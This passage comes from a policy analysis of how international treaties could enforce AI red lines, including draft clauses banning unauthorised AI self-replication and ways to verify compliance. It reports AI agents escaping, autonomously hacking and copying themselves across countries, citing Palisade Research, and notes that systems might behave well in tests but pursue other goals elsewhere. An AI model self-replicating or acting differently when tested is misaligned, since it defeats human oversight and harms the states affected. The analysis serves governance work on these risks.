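A treaty could leave a state worse off for staying silent than for reporting an incident. It could set a fixed reporting deadline, treat a missed deadline as a separate breach, and reduce what a state owes if it reports promptly. Outsiders would still have to check the reports. Anthropic has given METR, an independent research group, wide access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents. Conrad Stosz, who used to head the US government's AI testing centre, said that the October disclosures underscored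 the need for outside verification. States could write similar access into a treaty, although they would resist it for military systems.

### Do governments respond to damages?

Shavell's model is about people and firms, which pay damages with their own money, whereas a government pays with its taxpayers' money, and the ministers who approved a deployment may have left office by then. They may also care more about military advantage or prestige than about later damages. In the example above, State A's leaders might value the deployment at 10 for political reasons and accept the full cost.

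For commercial agents, State A can pass the cost on by requiring developers to insure themselves or repay whatever it owes abroad. Developers would then raise their prices. Shavell gives the example of taxi drivers: if they have to pay for their accidents, fares rise and people take fewer rides. State A's ministers would not need to respond to damages as long as its companies and their customers did.

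This does not work for an army's own agents, because no customer pays for them. A strict rule might still influence a government by embarrassing it or giving other states grounds to retaliate, but those effects are much harder to predict than a price. The economic case for strict rules is therefore stronger for private AI companies than for armed forces.

### Would routine breaches cheapen the red line?

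A red line is supposed to mark something exceptional. If AI agents crossed one ten times a year with little damage each time, governments would soon issue routine apologies, and a grave violation might attract no more attention than a minor one.

Careful drafting can avoid some of this. The line could cover only serious conduct and exclude, for example, a wrongly submitted form. States could also tolerate one or two slight breaches a year, as in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, or compensate victims of minor failures without calling those failures breaches.

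A diligence rule can weaken a red line in a different way. If an agent shut down a hospital in State B and a tribunal found that State A had complied because its licensing was careful, people in State B would reasonably wonder what the treaty prohibited. Tolerance for small errors is also appropriate only for harms that are acceptable in small numbers. Allowing each state one or two accidental releases of an agent that could disable a power grid would make no sense.

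## What must be proved, what excuses a state, and what follows a breach?

Suppose that State A and State B have signed a treaty, the agent has copied itself onto State B's servers anyway, and State B sues in a court that both states accept. The International Law Commission left rules of evidence out of its Articles, but it accepts in its commentary that the claimant must in principle prove the breach. State A must prove any excuse it pleads, since often only the state in breach knows all the relevant facts.

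### How the type of obligation changes the claim

If State A guaranteed that no agent under its jurisdiction would copy itself without permission, State B has to prove that the copying happened and that the agent was under State A's jurisdiction or control. It does not need to know how well State A supervised anyone. State B's experts can examine the copy because it is on State B's own servers, but they may struggle to trace it to a particular company, especially if the model's weights are public.

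Under an obligation of conduct, State B also has to show what State A knew or should have known, what it could reasonably have done, and what it failed to do. The company has the agent's logs and test results, and State A's regulator has the licensing file and inspection reports, but neither has much reason to give these records to State B.

### Inference in *Corfu Channel*

Britain had similar difficulty proving that Albania knew about the mines in its waters. The International Court of Justice (1949) held that Albania's control of the waters did not shift the burden of proof. But because such control often prevents a victim from obtaining direct evidence, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

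One group of facts concerned Albania's behaviour. Its lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. When British minesweepers found the minefield in November 1946, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, even though laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also did not investigate the explosions, while Greece immediately set up an inquiry.

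The other group concerned what the lookouts could have seen. The Court sent experts to the Albanian coast, where they tested how visible a blacked-out boat was at night. They estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours, and part of their route lay within about 500 metres of the shore.

The Court required stronger proof of the more serious charge that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A witness swore he had seen two Yugoslav minesweepers load mines shortly before the explosions, but the Court did not consider this enough. State B would likewise find it easier to prove that officials ignored a danger than that they released the agent on purpose.

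Before the International Court of Justice, Britain had to establish the facts that supported each inference. An editorial comment therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the Court's approach shifted the burden of proof in practice. But the Court did say that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and that it cannot avoid doing so by pleading ignorance.

In an AI case, State B could try to show what State A knew from a company's reports to the regulator, earlier incidents with the same model, and State A's reaction to the escape. This approach works best against a government that watches its companies as closely as Albania watched the Corfu Channel. A government that never inspects its companies leaves less evidence of what it knew, so State B would have to argue that the government should have inspected them.

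### Missed steps as evidence

As in the river cases, State B would find a missed step easier to prove than a lack of care. If the treaty required a test before licensing and State A could not produce the report, a court could reasonably infer that no test took place.

A missed step can also help to prove a different breach. The International Court of Justice treated Albania's failure to announce the minefield, even after the British sweep, as evidence that Albania had known about it earlier. If State A discovered the copies and did not warn State B, its silence could breach a duty to notify and also suggest that officials were hiding something.

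### Force majeure, distress and necessity

The Articles list six circumstances that excuse a breach. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures depend on what the other state has agreed to or done. The other three are more relevant after an AI accident, and the table summarises the International Law Commission's conditions for each.

| Excuse | What the state must show | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
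| Force majeure (Article 23) | An irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. | The situation is due to the state's own conduct, or the state assumed the risk. |
| Distress (Article 24) | The person who acted had no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. | The situation is due to the state's own conduct, or the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger. |
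| Necessity (Article 25) | The act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community. | The state contributed to the situation, or the obligation excludes the excuse. |

These excuses matter most when State A has given a guarantee. If State A owed only due diligence and was careful, it has no breach to excuse. If it was careless, a plea of force majeure will usually fail for that reason.

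A successful excuse does not end the obligation. State A must comply again as soon as the emergency is over, and it may still have to compensate State B for material loss. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning its part of the dam project but accepted that it could still owe compensation.

### Could an unforeseen AI action be force majeure?

Force majeure typically applies when a storm blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace or rebels seize part of a country. It does not apply just because compliance has become difficult or expensive. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, France tried to use it to justify removing two of its agents from a Pacific island, where it had promised New Zealand that they would stay for three years. The tribunal rejected the plea because force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility".

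Negligence also defeats the plea, even if the harm was an accident. In 1906 a bullet fired during a French warship's rifle practice killed an American naval officer whose ship was entering a Chinese harbour. The United States argued that the French officers should have stopped firing, and it obtained reparation.

For force majeure, the International Law Commission requires an event that was neither foreseen "nor of an easily foreseeable kind". Since OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, governments have been able to foresee that an AI agent might escape, even if it does so in a way nobody predicted. State A would also struggle to show that compliance was impossible, because it could have kept the agent offline or refused the licence. Its best argument is that nobody could have stopped the copying once it had started.

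State B would reply that State A created that situation by licensing the agent. This would not automatically rule out force majeure, because a state's contribution to the situation bars the excuse only if it was substantial. A state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still rely on the excuse if its contribution did not make the event any less unforeseen. State A might qualify if the agent had passed thorough tests and then behaved in a way that no AI system had before, but not if the tests had revealed attempts at self-copying.

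A state can also accept the risk in advance, through the treaty, its conduct or a unilateral act. The acceptance must be unequivocal and directed to the states owed the obligation, so a licence granted to a company is not enough. A clear guarantee against self-copying is probably enough, because the Commission says that force majeure should not excuse a state that undertook to prevent the particular situation. The words "shall ensure" are too ambiguous to establish that a state accepted the risk. If State B wants State A to bear the risk of unforeseen AI behaviour, it should ask for a sentence in the treaty stating this. State A could still plead force majeure if, for example, an invading army seized a data centre and disabled its safeguards.

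### Could an emergency justify crossing the line?

Distress usually concerns a pilot or a ship's captain. In an AI case, a doctor at a public hospital might connect an isolated agent to the internet because patients on life support would otherwise die. The excuse would apply only if the doctor had no other reasonable way of saving them, and it would fail if the agent was likely to endanger as many people elsewhere. Similarly, a state could not rely on distress if its damaged nuclear submarine was likely to contaminate the port where it sought refuge.

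Necessity covers dangers to a state's essential interests or those of the international community. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British territorial waters and threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, but no state protested.

State A might similarly release a self-copying program to remove a runaway agent that was attacking hospitals. To plead necessity, State A would have to prove that it had no lawful alternative, even a more expensive one. If State A's own companies had built the runaway agent, State B could argue that State A had contributed to the emergency. Necessity is stricter than force majeure about such contributions, although a contribution must still be more than incidental to defeat the plea.

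A government might also plead necessity because it feared that a rival would build a prohibited system first. The plea would probably fail, since the Commission does not accept a peril that is "merely apprehended or contingent". Negotiators can exclude necessity altogether, and the words "never under any circumstances" in the Chemical Weapons Convention arguably do so.

### Stopping the breach and preventing another

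If State A has no excuse, it must end any continuing breach. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said this may require a state to revoke the administrative and legislative measures that constitute the wrongful act. State A might therefore have to withdraw the agent's licence and order the company to shut down the copies. It could not object that a shutdown would cost the company far more than it would benefit State B, because the duty to end a breach has no proportionality limit.

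State A may also have to offer guarantees of non-repetition. In the *LaGrand* case, the United States had failed to inform German prisoners of their right to consular help, and Germany asked for an assurance that it would not happen again. The Court accepted a US commitment to carry out specific measures, and noted that a state may be unable to give a firm guarantee. The same approach would suit AI well, because State A could promise a specific precaution, such as isolating its test systems from the internet.

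### Why Bosnia received no compensation

Reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction, such as an apology or a court's declaration of the breach. Restitution would mean restoring State B's systems, but it would be impossible if the agent had published secret data. State B would also have to limit its own losses, so if it found the copies and carelessly left them running for a month, it could not claim compensation for the damage it could have avoided.

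State B can establish a breach without proving damage, but to obtain compensation it must prove both damage and a causal link. In paragraphs 433 to 438 of the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice rejected both the argument that causation was impossible to establish for climate change and the argument that courts should presume it. The claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court considered this standard flexible because the required link can vary with the rule and the injury. A state does not escape reparation merely because the damage had other causes.

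The standard can be demanding when the breach is a failure to prevent something, as the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment shows. Serbia was in breach whether or not its pressure would have worked, but Bosnia's claim for compensation depended on that question. The International Court of Justice (2007) required Bosnia to show "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty, and the evidence did not show this. By 13 votes to two, the Court decided that a declaration of the breach was sufficient and ordered neither compensation nor guarantees of non-repetition.

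This approach can leave a victim without compensation when prevention was likely but not certain to succeed. Suppose a proper inspection would have had a 60 per cent chance of finding the agent's flaw, and the agent caused $100 million of damage in State B. State A's neglect deprived State B of a 60 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, and that chance was worth $60 million on average. Under the approach in *Bosnian Genocide*, State B would probably receive nothing.

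State B would have a stronger claim if the missing precaution would clearly have prevented the harm. In *Corfu Channel*, a warning could have kept the British ships out of the minefield, and the Court later awarded Britain about £844,000. The causal link would be similarly direct if State A had ignored its own duty to keep test systems offline and the agent had escaped through the internet connection. The link would be much weaker if State A's only failure had been to underfund its regulator.

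The Court has sometimes eased this burden. In 2022 it required Uganda, which had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, to prove that its failures as an occupying power had not caused particular injuries there. State B could ask for the same treatment because State A controls the evidence, but regulating a company is very different from occupying territory. An AI treaty could expressly reverse the burden.

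A guarantee would make compensation much easier to obtain. The breach would be the copying itself, so State B would only have to show that the copying caused its losses. It would not have to show that better regulation would have prevented the copying.

### Who may bring a claim

State B can claim as an injured state because the agent copied itself onto State B's servers. Under Article 42, a breach can also injure every other party if it radically changes the position of them all, as breaching a disarmament treaty might. Breaching a ban on building superintelligence could plausibly have the same effect.

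Uninjured states may also be able to claim. In paragraphs 439 to 443 of its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that duties to protect the climate are owed to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*) under customary law, and to all other parties (*erga omnes partes*) under the climate treaties. An uninjured state that is owed such a duty can demand that the state in breach end the breach and offer guarantees of non-repetition. It can also demand reparation for the victims, but not for itself.

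Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, note that these claims still need a court with jurisdiction and that there is some uncertainty about which duties qualify. The Court has considered whether states have a common interest in compliance, how important the rights are, and whether two states could perform the duty between themselves. It has not explained whether every provision of a qualifying treaty counts. Its climate opinion first referred to the treaties' obligations in general, and then only to their "main mitigation obligations". A duty to file reports on AI agents might therefore not qualify unless the treaty said that parties owed it to one another collectively.

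### Countermeasures

If State A refuses to comply, State B may take countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing one of its obligations towards State A, such as an agreement to supply computer chips. The International Law Commission allows this only to induce compliance, not to punish. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. State B must normally call on State A to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, though it can act urgently to preserve its rights. It must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions.

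State B might prefer to enter the company's computers and disable the agent remotely. That could qualify as an urgent countermeasure if it did not amount to force, but permanently deleting the company's data would be harder to justify. The Commission left open whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures.

Countermeasures are also risky, because if a court later finds that State A was not in breach, State B will have acted unlawfully. The risk is greater under an obligation of conduct, since State B may not learn how careful State A was until long after taking countermeasures.

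## Which type of obligation can each AI red line carry?

A victim can enforce a guarantee more easily than a duty of care, but no state can honestly guarantee how its companies' AI agents will behave in every case. Negotiators therefore need to choose the type of obligation separately for each red line, and sometimes for each part of one.

### Three tests

To choose between an obligation of conduct and an obligation of result for a red line, it helps to ask whether the state itself controls the act, whether other states can observe and count it, and whether a single occurrence would be catastrophic.

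A state can safely promise a result when it controls the act, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But compliance with a treaty banning AI-generated images of child abuse would depend on a huge number of private users, so a government that promised that no such image would ever appear would soon break its promise.

An obligation of result also needs an event that everyone can recognise, such as a training run exceeding a limit on computing power. Other proposed red lines are much vaguer. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, would forbid AI systems to "unduly increase" their power and influence. Two states could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether an increase was undue.

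Catastrophic risks seem to call for the strictest guarantee available. But a state breaches a guarantee only after the catastrophe has happened, so these risks also call for duties that apply earlier, such as testing and licensing.

The tests can conflict. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, the state does not control the act, other states cannot see it, and one success could kill millions. A sensible treaty would impose obligations of result for related matters the state does control, such as which chatbots it allows on the market, and require due diligence for the rest.

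### Applying the tests to seven red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six areas of risk came up at every one. This is only moderate evidence of wider agreement, because the campaign organized the workshops itself. The table covers those six areas and adds mass surveillance by states, which the campaign gives as an example of a red line but does not include in the six.

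| Red line | Does the state control the act? | Can other states observe and count it? | Could one occurrence be catastrophic? | Suitable duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | Only its own campaigns | Poorly, because effects are slow and people disagree about what counts | Rarely | Result for the state's own campaigns, diligence for private ones |
| Children's safety | Rarely | Abuse images can be counted, but manipulative conversations are hard to find | Not for a whole society, though the harm to a child is grave | Result for criminal laws and tests before release, diligence for enforcement |
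| Loss of control | Only in its own laboratories and armed forces | Partly, for example when copies reach foreign servers | Yes | A layered rule, drafted below |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Only its own programmes | Rarely, when the help consists of a private conversation | Yes | Result for the state's own conduct and for tests before release, diligence for private misuse |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Only its own agencies | The damage is often visible, but its source may not be | Yes, if an attack disables a power grid | Result for the state's own attacks and for licensing, diligence for private attackers |
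| Lethal autonomous weapons | Mostly | The strike is visible, but the human decision behind it is not | Possibly, through escalation | Result, with a duty to keep records |
| State mass surveillance | Almost entirely | Poorly, because agencies work in secret | Rarely, because the harm builds up | Result, with a duty to open records to inspectors |

Autonomous weapons show the limits of the control test. An army chooses its weapons, so a state can promise never to use one without meaningful human control. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports discussions in which experts thought it would always be difficult to verify whether a human operator was rubber-stamping the machine's choice. A treaty could require armies to record who approved each strike, what information they had and how long they took. These records would not prove that anyone exercised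 judgement, but a state would struggle to defend an officer shown to have approved 200 targets in ten minutes.

Mass surveillance fits an obligation of result even better, since the state both orders it and can stop it. GPD (2026), a digital rights organisation, describes broad agreement among international bodies and civil society on the need for red lines against biometric mass surveillance, but these are not the governments that would have to stop it. The victims usually live in the state that watches them, so no foreign government is itself injured. The treaty would therefore need to say that any party can bring a claim.

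Manipulation is the worst candidate for a general guarantee. Participants in the same expert meeting, which The Future Society held in London in December 2025, expected disputes over what counts as "material" manipulation and whether an AI system caused a particular psychological harm. Some feared that demands for quantifiable evidence would prevent any action. An obligation of diligence partly addresses that concern, because a state can breach it by failing to supervise a company, even if nobody can measure how many people the company influenced.

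Several participants preferred to address weapons of mass destruction by building on the biological and chemical weapons conventions instead of negotiating a new, possibly weaker treaty. That makes sense for governments' own programmes, which those conventions already ban outright. This approach helps less with a company's chatbot, because the conventions' rules on private actors don't specify how carefully a state must test software.

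### What national laws already prohibit

If many countries already banned the same things, negotiators could copy the wording. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this is true in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI up to the end of July.

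They found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 concern a capability (what a system can do, however it is used), and 13 concern a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. By contrast, Schwab and colleagues describe the international debate as largely focused on capabilities, with developers having to show before release that a model lacks dangerous ones.

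The difference arises because legislatures are used to regulating what people do. It also affects enforcement, because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can punish a use only after somebody has misused the system.

The campaign's six areas account for 43 per cent of the prohibitions. Only one prohibition addresses help with weapons of mass destruction, and none addresses offensive cyber capabilities. Hacking with AI may still be illegal in these countries, because the study left out general laws that do not mention AI-specific harms. It also excluded defence, the United States and China, so it cannot show what the states with the most powerful systems prohibit. The results suggest that negotiators will find plenty of national wording on manipulation, children and surveillance, but very little on the most destructive risks.

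Enforcement is also weak. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent do not name anyone who would detect a breach. The problem is more common among absolute bans. Of these, 27 out of 39 name no means of detection, partly because many are in criminal statutes or ethics charters that rely on complaints. No prohibition in the sample defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

The jurisdictions that address loss of control take incompatible approaches. Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people, which resembles a guarantee. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, which is a procedural step. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, and the EU's code of practice tells developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. Treaty negotiators would have to choose among these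 approaches before negotiating the details.

### Four drafts of a ban on self-replication

In a ban on unauthorised self-replication, the definition of what is banned matters as much as the type of duty. According to IDAIS, no AI system should "be able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, showed that openly released models could already do this, installing full working copies of themselves on other machines without human help. A treaty that banned the ability would put some states in breach on its first day, so the drafts below ban the act.

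*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision", including the model's weights and the software needed to run them. This definition is a usable starting point, but "supervision" is the wrong word for a treaty, because a company may deliberately let software start extra copies unsupervised on its own servers when demand rises. The drafts instead require "authorisation" from both the agent's operator and whoever controls the destination machine. If the operator's authorisation were enough, State A's intelligence service could authorise an agent to spread through machines in State B.

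The *guarantee* reads: "Each Party shall ensure that no AI system operating under its jurisdiction or control replicates itself without authorisation. A Party is in breach whenever this happens, whatever care it took."

The *diligence draft* reads: "Each Party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent AI systems under its jurisdiction or control from replicating themselves without authorisation. A Party that fails to take them is in breach whether or not any system replicates itself."

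The *reversed-burden draft* adds one sentence to the diligence draft: "If a system does replicate itself without authorisation, the Party where it was operating is in breach unless that Party proves that it took all reasonable measures." This is related to IDAIS's proposal that developers should have to demonstrate before release that their systems will not cross red lines, but the state would have to prove its care after the replication has happened.

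The *layered draft* has four clauses:

1. No Party shall operate an AI system that replicates itself without authorisation. Whatever a system does while a Party's organs, or people acting on its instructions, operate it counts as that Party's own act, even if it contravenes their instructions.
2. Each Party shall have a law in force that requires a licence for AI systems above an agreed capability threshold, and shall license no system that has not passed the agreed tests. It shall maintain the ability to shut down every copy of a licensed system that the licence holder runs or supplies to others. It shall notify affected Parties within 72 hours of learning that a system has replicated itself without authorisation.
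3. Each Party shall exercise due diligence to prevent private people under its jurisdiction from causing or allowing unauthorised replication, and is in breach if it does not, whether or not any system replicates itself.
4. The Party where the system was operating, and any Party that licensed it, shall compensate other Parties for the resulting damage, including the cost of finding and removing copies, even if neither is in breach.

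The first two clauses impose obligations of result. Under clause 2, State A promises to have the law and to refuse licences to systems that fail, both of which depend on its own officials. It does not promise that every company will apply for a licence, because it cannot know about all of them.

### Who is in breach?

Four cases show how the drafts differ. In each, an agent copies itself onto servers in State B, which has to pay for the clean-up.

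- A government laboratory in State A tests an agent thoroughly and tells it to stay on the laboratory's servers, but it copies itself anyway.
- A licensed company in State A loses control of its agent, although State A's regulator did everything it reasonably could.
- An unlicensed company in State A loses control of its agent. State A requires licences by law, but it employs no inspectors and ignored two warnings about this company.
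- After the treaty enters into force, State A licenses a company to publish a model's weights. Somebody in State C downloads and runs the model, and State C had no reason to expect trouble.

The table shows which state would be in breach.

| Case | Guarantee | Diligence draft | Reversed-burden draft | Layered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | State A | Nobody, if the laboratory was careful enough | State A, unless it proves its care | State A |
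| Licensed company, careful state | State A | Nobody | Nobody, if State A can produce its records | Nobody, but State A must pay compensation |
| Unlicensed company, careless state | State A | State A, if State B can prove the carelessness | State A | State A, which must also pay compensation |
| Published weights run in State C | State C | Nobody, unless State A was careless in allowing publication | State C, unless it proves its care | State A, because it licensed copies it cannot shut down; States A and C must both pay compensation |

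The guarantee is the simplest to apply, but it produces a perverse outcome for published weights. State C is in breach although it neither made the model nor knew about it, while State A, which allowed publication, is not. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in one of Palisade's tests, an agent moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, averaging about 50 minutes per successful jump. If a real agent did this, a country that was itself a victim could be in breach within the hour, as soon as the copy it received moved on.

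The diligence draft is fairer to State C but too lenient on State A's own laboratory. State A's government chose to build the agent, ran it and held all the records, yet State B would have to show that State A's scientists were careless. Clause 1 of the layered draft removes that problem by treating the agent's conduct as the state's own.

Reversing the burden of proof would help State B most against a careless state, which has no inspection records to produce. A careful State A that wanted to keep its laboratory secret could also lose, because it would have to reveal its tests to win the case. That is a reasonable demand to make of a state that runs such agents. The result is less attractive for State C, because a poor country may have done all that could be expected of it and still lack the documents to prove it.

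Under the layered draft, the careful state pays even though it has broken no rule, which gives it a reason to limit how many agents its companies run. The careless state's licensing law satisfies the first part of clause 2, but the state breaches clause 3 by lacking inspectors and ignoring warnings. Under a treaty with only the first two clauses, that government would have escaped responsibility.

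The most drastic effect of the layered draft is that it bans open publication of the weights of every model above the threshold. Nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded, so State A breaches clause 2 as soon as it licenses publication, even if no agent ever escapes. The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests something similar in its "termination principle", which would prohibit developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. States that value open models would want a high threshold or an exception. Nobody would be in breach over weights already public when the treaty takes effect, but State C would have to pay alone, so an international fund would be fairer.

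### What other states could check

A duty that nobody can check favours governments that hide their violations. Verification therefore limits which obligations of result are worth writing down.

Other states could check much of clause 2 without new technology. They could read the licensing law, and the treaty could let inspectors see the licence files and time a shutdown drill with a watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that when all the chips are in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

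Checking what a licensed company actually runs is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely separate ways to do it. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Together, the six methods could eventually show whether a developer had tested its models as the rules required. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. Determined governments could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

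One method would record timestamped fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explains. Another method would check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer trusted servers at known locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as non-invasive, so governments should find it easier to accept.

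These methods suit large operations, but a runaway agent may need just one server. Baker and colleagues limit most of their conclusions to operations that run thousands of advanced chips for several months. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI located facilities holding just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

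Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, because inspectors would first have to find them all. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching that building closely. Inspectors cannot watch every computer in the world, which is another reason to restrict publication of the most capable models.

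Governments themselves would also be hard to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. Fifteen use technology that major providers already operate commercially, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. State B therefore could not confirm from outside that State A's army was obeying clause 1. It would probably learn of a violation only if it found a copy on its own servers, somebody talked, or its spies found out. Clause 1 is still worth having because the state controls the act and the rule is clear once evidence appears.

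They can partly compensate by making obstruction a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation. The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids deliberate concealment and allows inspections of suspected sites when there is credible information. It also protects whistleblowers and their relatives, so a government that punished an engineer for talking would violate the agreement. State B could prove such a breach without finding the hidden agent.

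Even the host government will often know nothing about small-scale private misbehaviour. Due diligence fits such cases best, because a tribunal can examine whether the government looked for it, even when nobody can establish everything the government missed.

### Would a layered rule reward paperwork?

Critics could object, with good grounds in national practice, that clause 2 lets a government collect certificates while its agents stay dangerous. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, only six of them in binding law. Ninety involved self-assessment, and most of those that named a safety test did not say what result would count as a pass. In Japan and Taiwan, many prohibitions require precautions, and anyone who takes them has complied even if the harm occurs.

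Negotiators can reduce the problem by requiring performance instead of documents. For example, they can require a drill that shows whether the system stops, rather than a shutdown plan, which is easy to write. A deadline for reporting incidents is also hard to satisfy with a policy manual. Such a deadline would be an advance, because outside the EU no law in the sample currently requires developers to report serious AI incidents. Clauses 3 and 4 also help, because complete paperwork does not excuse careless supervision or a failure to pay.

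The Future Society's participants noted that a system might behave well during pre-licensing tests and pursue other goals elsewhere, so a regulator could in good faith certify an agent that later escaped. Testing should therefore be a minimum condition for a licence, and the state should remain obliged to monitor any agent that passes.

### Is due diligence too weak for irreversible harm?

Under the layered draft, a careful state commits no breach if a private company's agent causes a catastrophe, which is hard to accept for a red line.

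Turning clause 3 into a guarantee would put the state in breach after a catastrophe, but a government already taking every reasonable precaution could do nothing more to prevent one except refuse the licence. If negotiators want states to refuse, they should say so directly. For the most dangerous systems, clause 2 could forbid any licence until the parties agree that such systems are controllable. State A would then breach an obligation of result as soon as it issued a licence, before any system escaped.

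This works only while dangerous systems need large, visible facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of computing power at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more places to search. If better methods eventually let people build a catastrophic system with a few dozen chips, a ban on issuing licences would stop only those who applied for one. An unlicensed group could then cause the disaster whether its government owed a guarantee or due diligence. That is a strong reason to track chips now, while only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones.

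### Would the major powers accept obligations of result?

Participants at The Future Society's meeting expected governments to avoid binding limits and to claim national security exemptions. They considered coordination between the United States and China a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control.

Finke assumes that great powers in such an agreement would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also thinks a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. But he notes that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections when they feared nuclear war enough. A serious accident could change their attitude to AI in the same way.

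The layered draft would require the United States and China to pass a law, refuse certain licences, keep a working means of shutdown and report incidents they knew about. These duties are lighter than the word "result" suggests, because neither country would have to guarantee the behaviour of its companies' agents. Compensation would probably be the hardest clause for them to accept, because they would expect to pay most often. Negotiators could leave it to a later protocol, though that would weaken the incentive to limit the number of agents.

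If negotiators have to concede something, they should concede money before they accept a national security exemption, which would do more damage. Clause 1 bans the state's own acts and is aimed at armies, intelligence services and state laboratories, so exempting them would leave it with almost nothing to ban.

Other countries could start without the major powers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the Mine Ban Treaty as proof that smaller states can agree on binding rules without the largest military powers. That precedent suits a red line on surveillance, because each government can stop its own agencies. It suits one on self-replication much less, because a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that build the agents. IDAIS proposes making access to global markets conditional on domestic rules that pass an international audit. This could put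 pressure on companies that want customers abroad, but not on military laboratories, which have no foreign customers.
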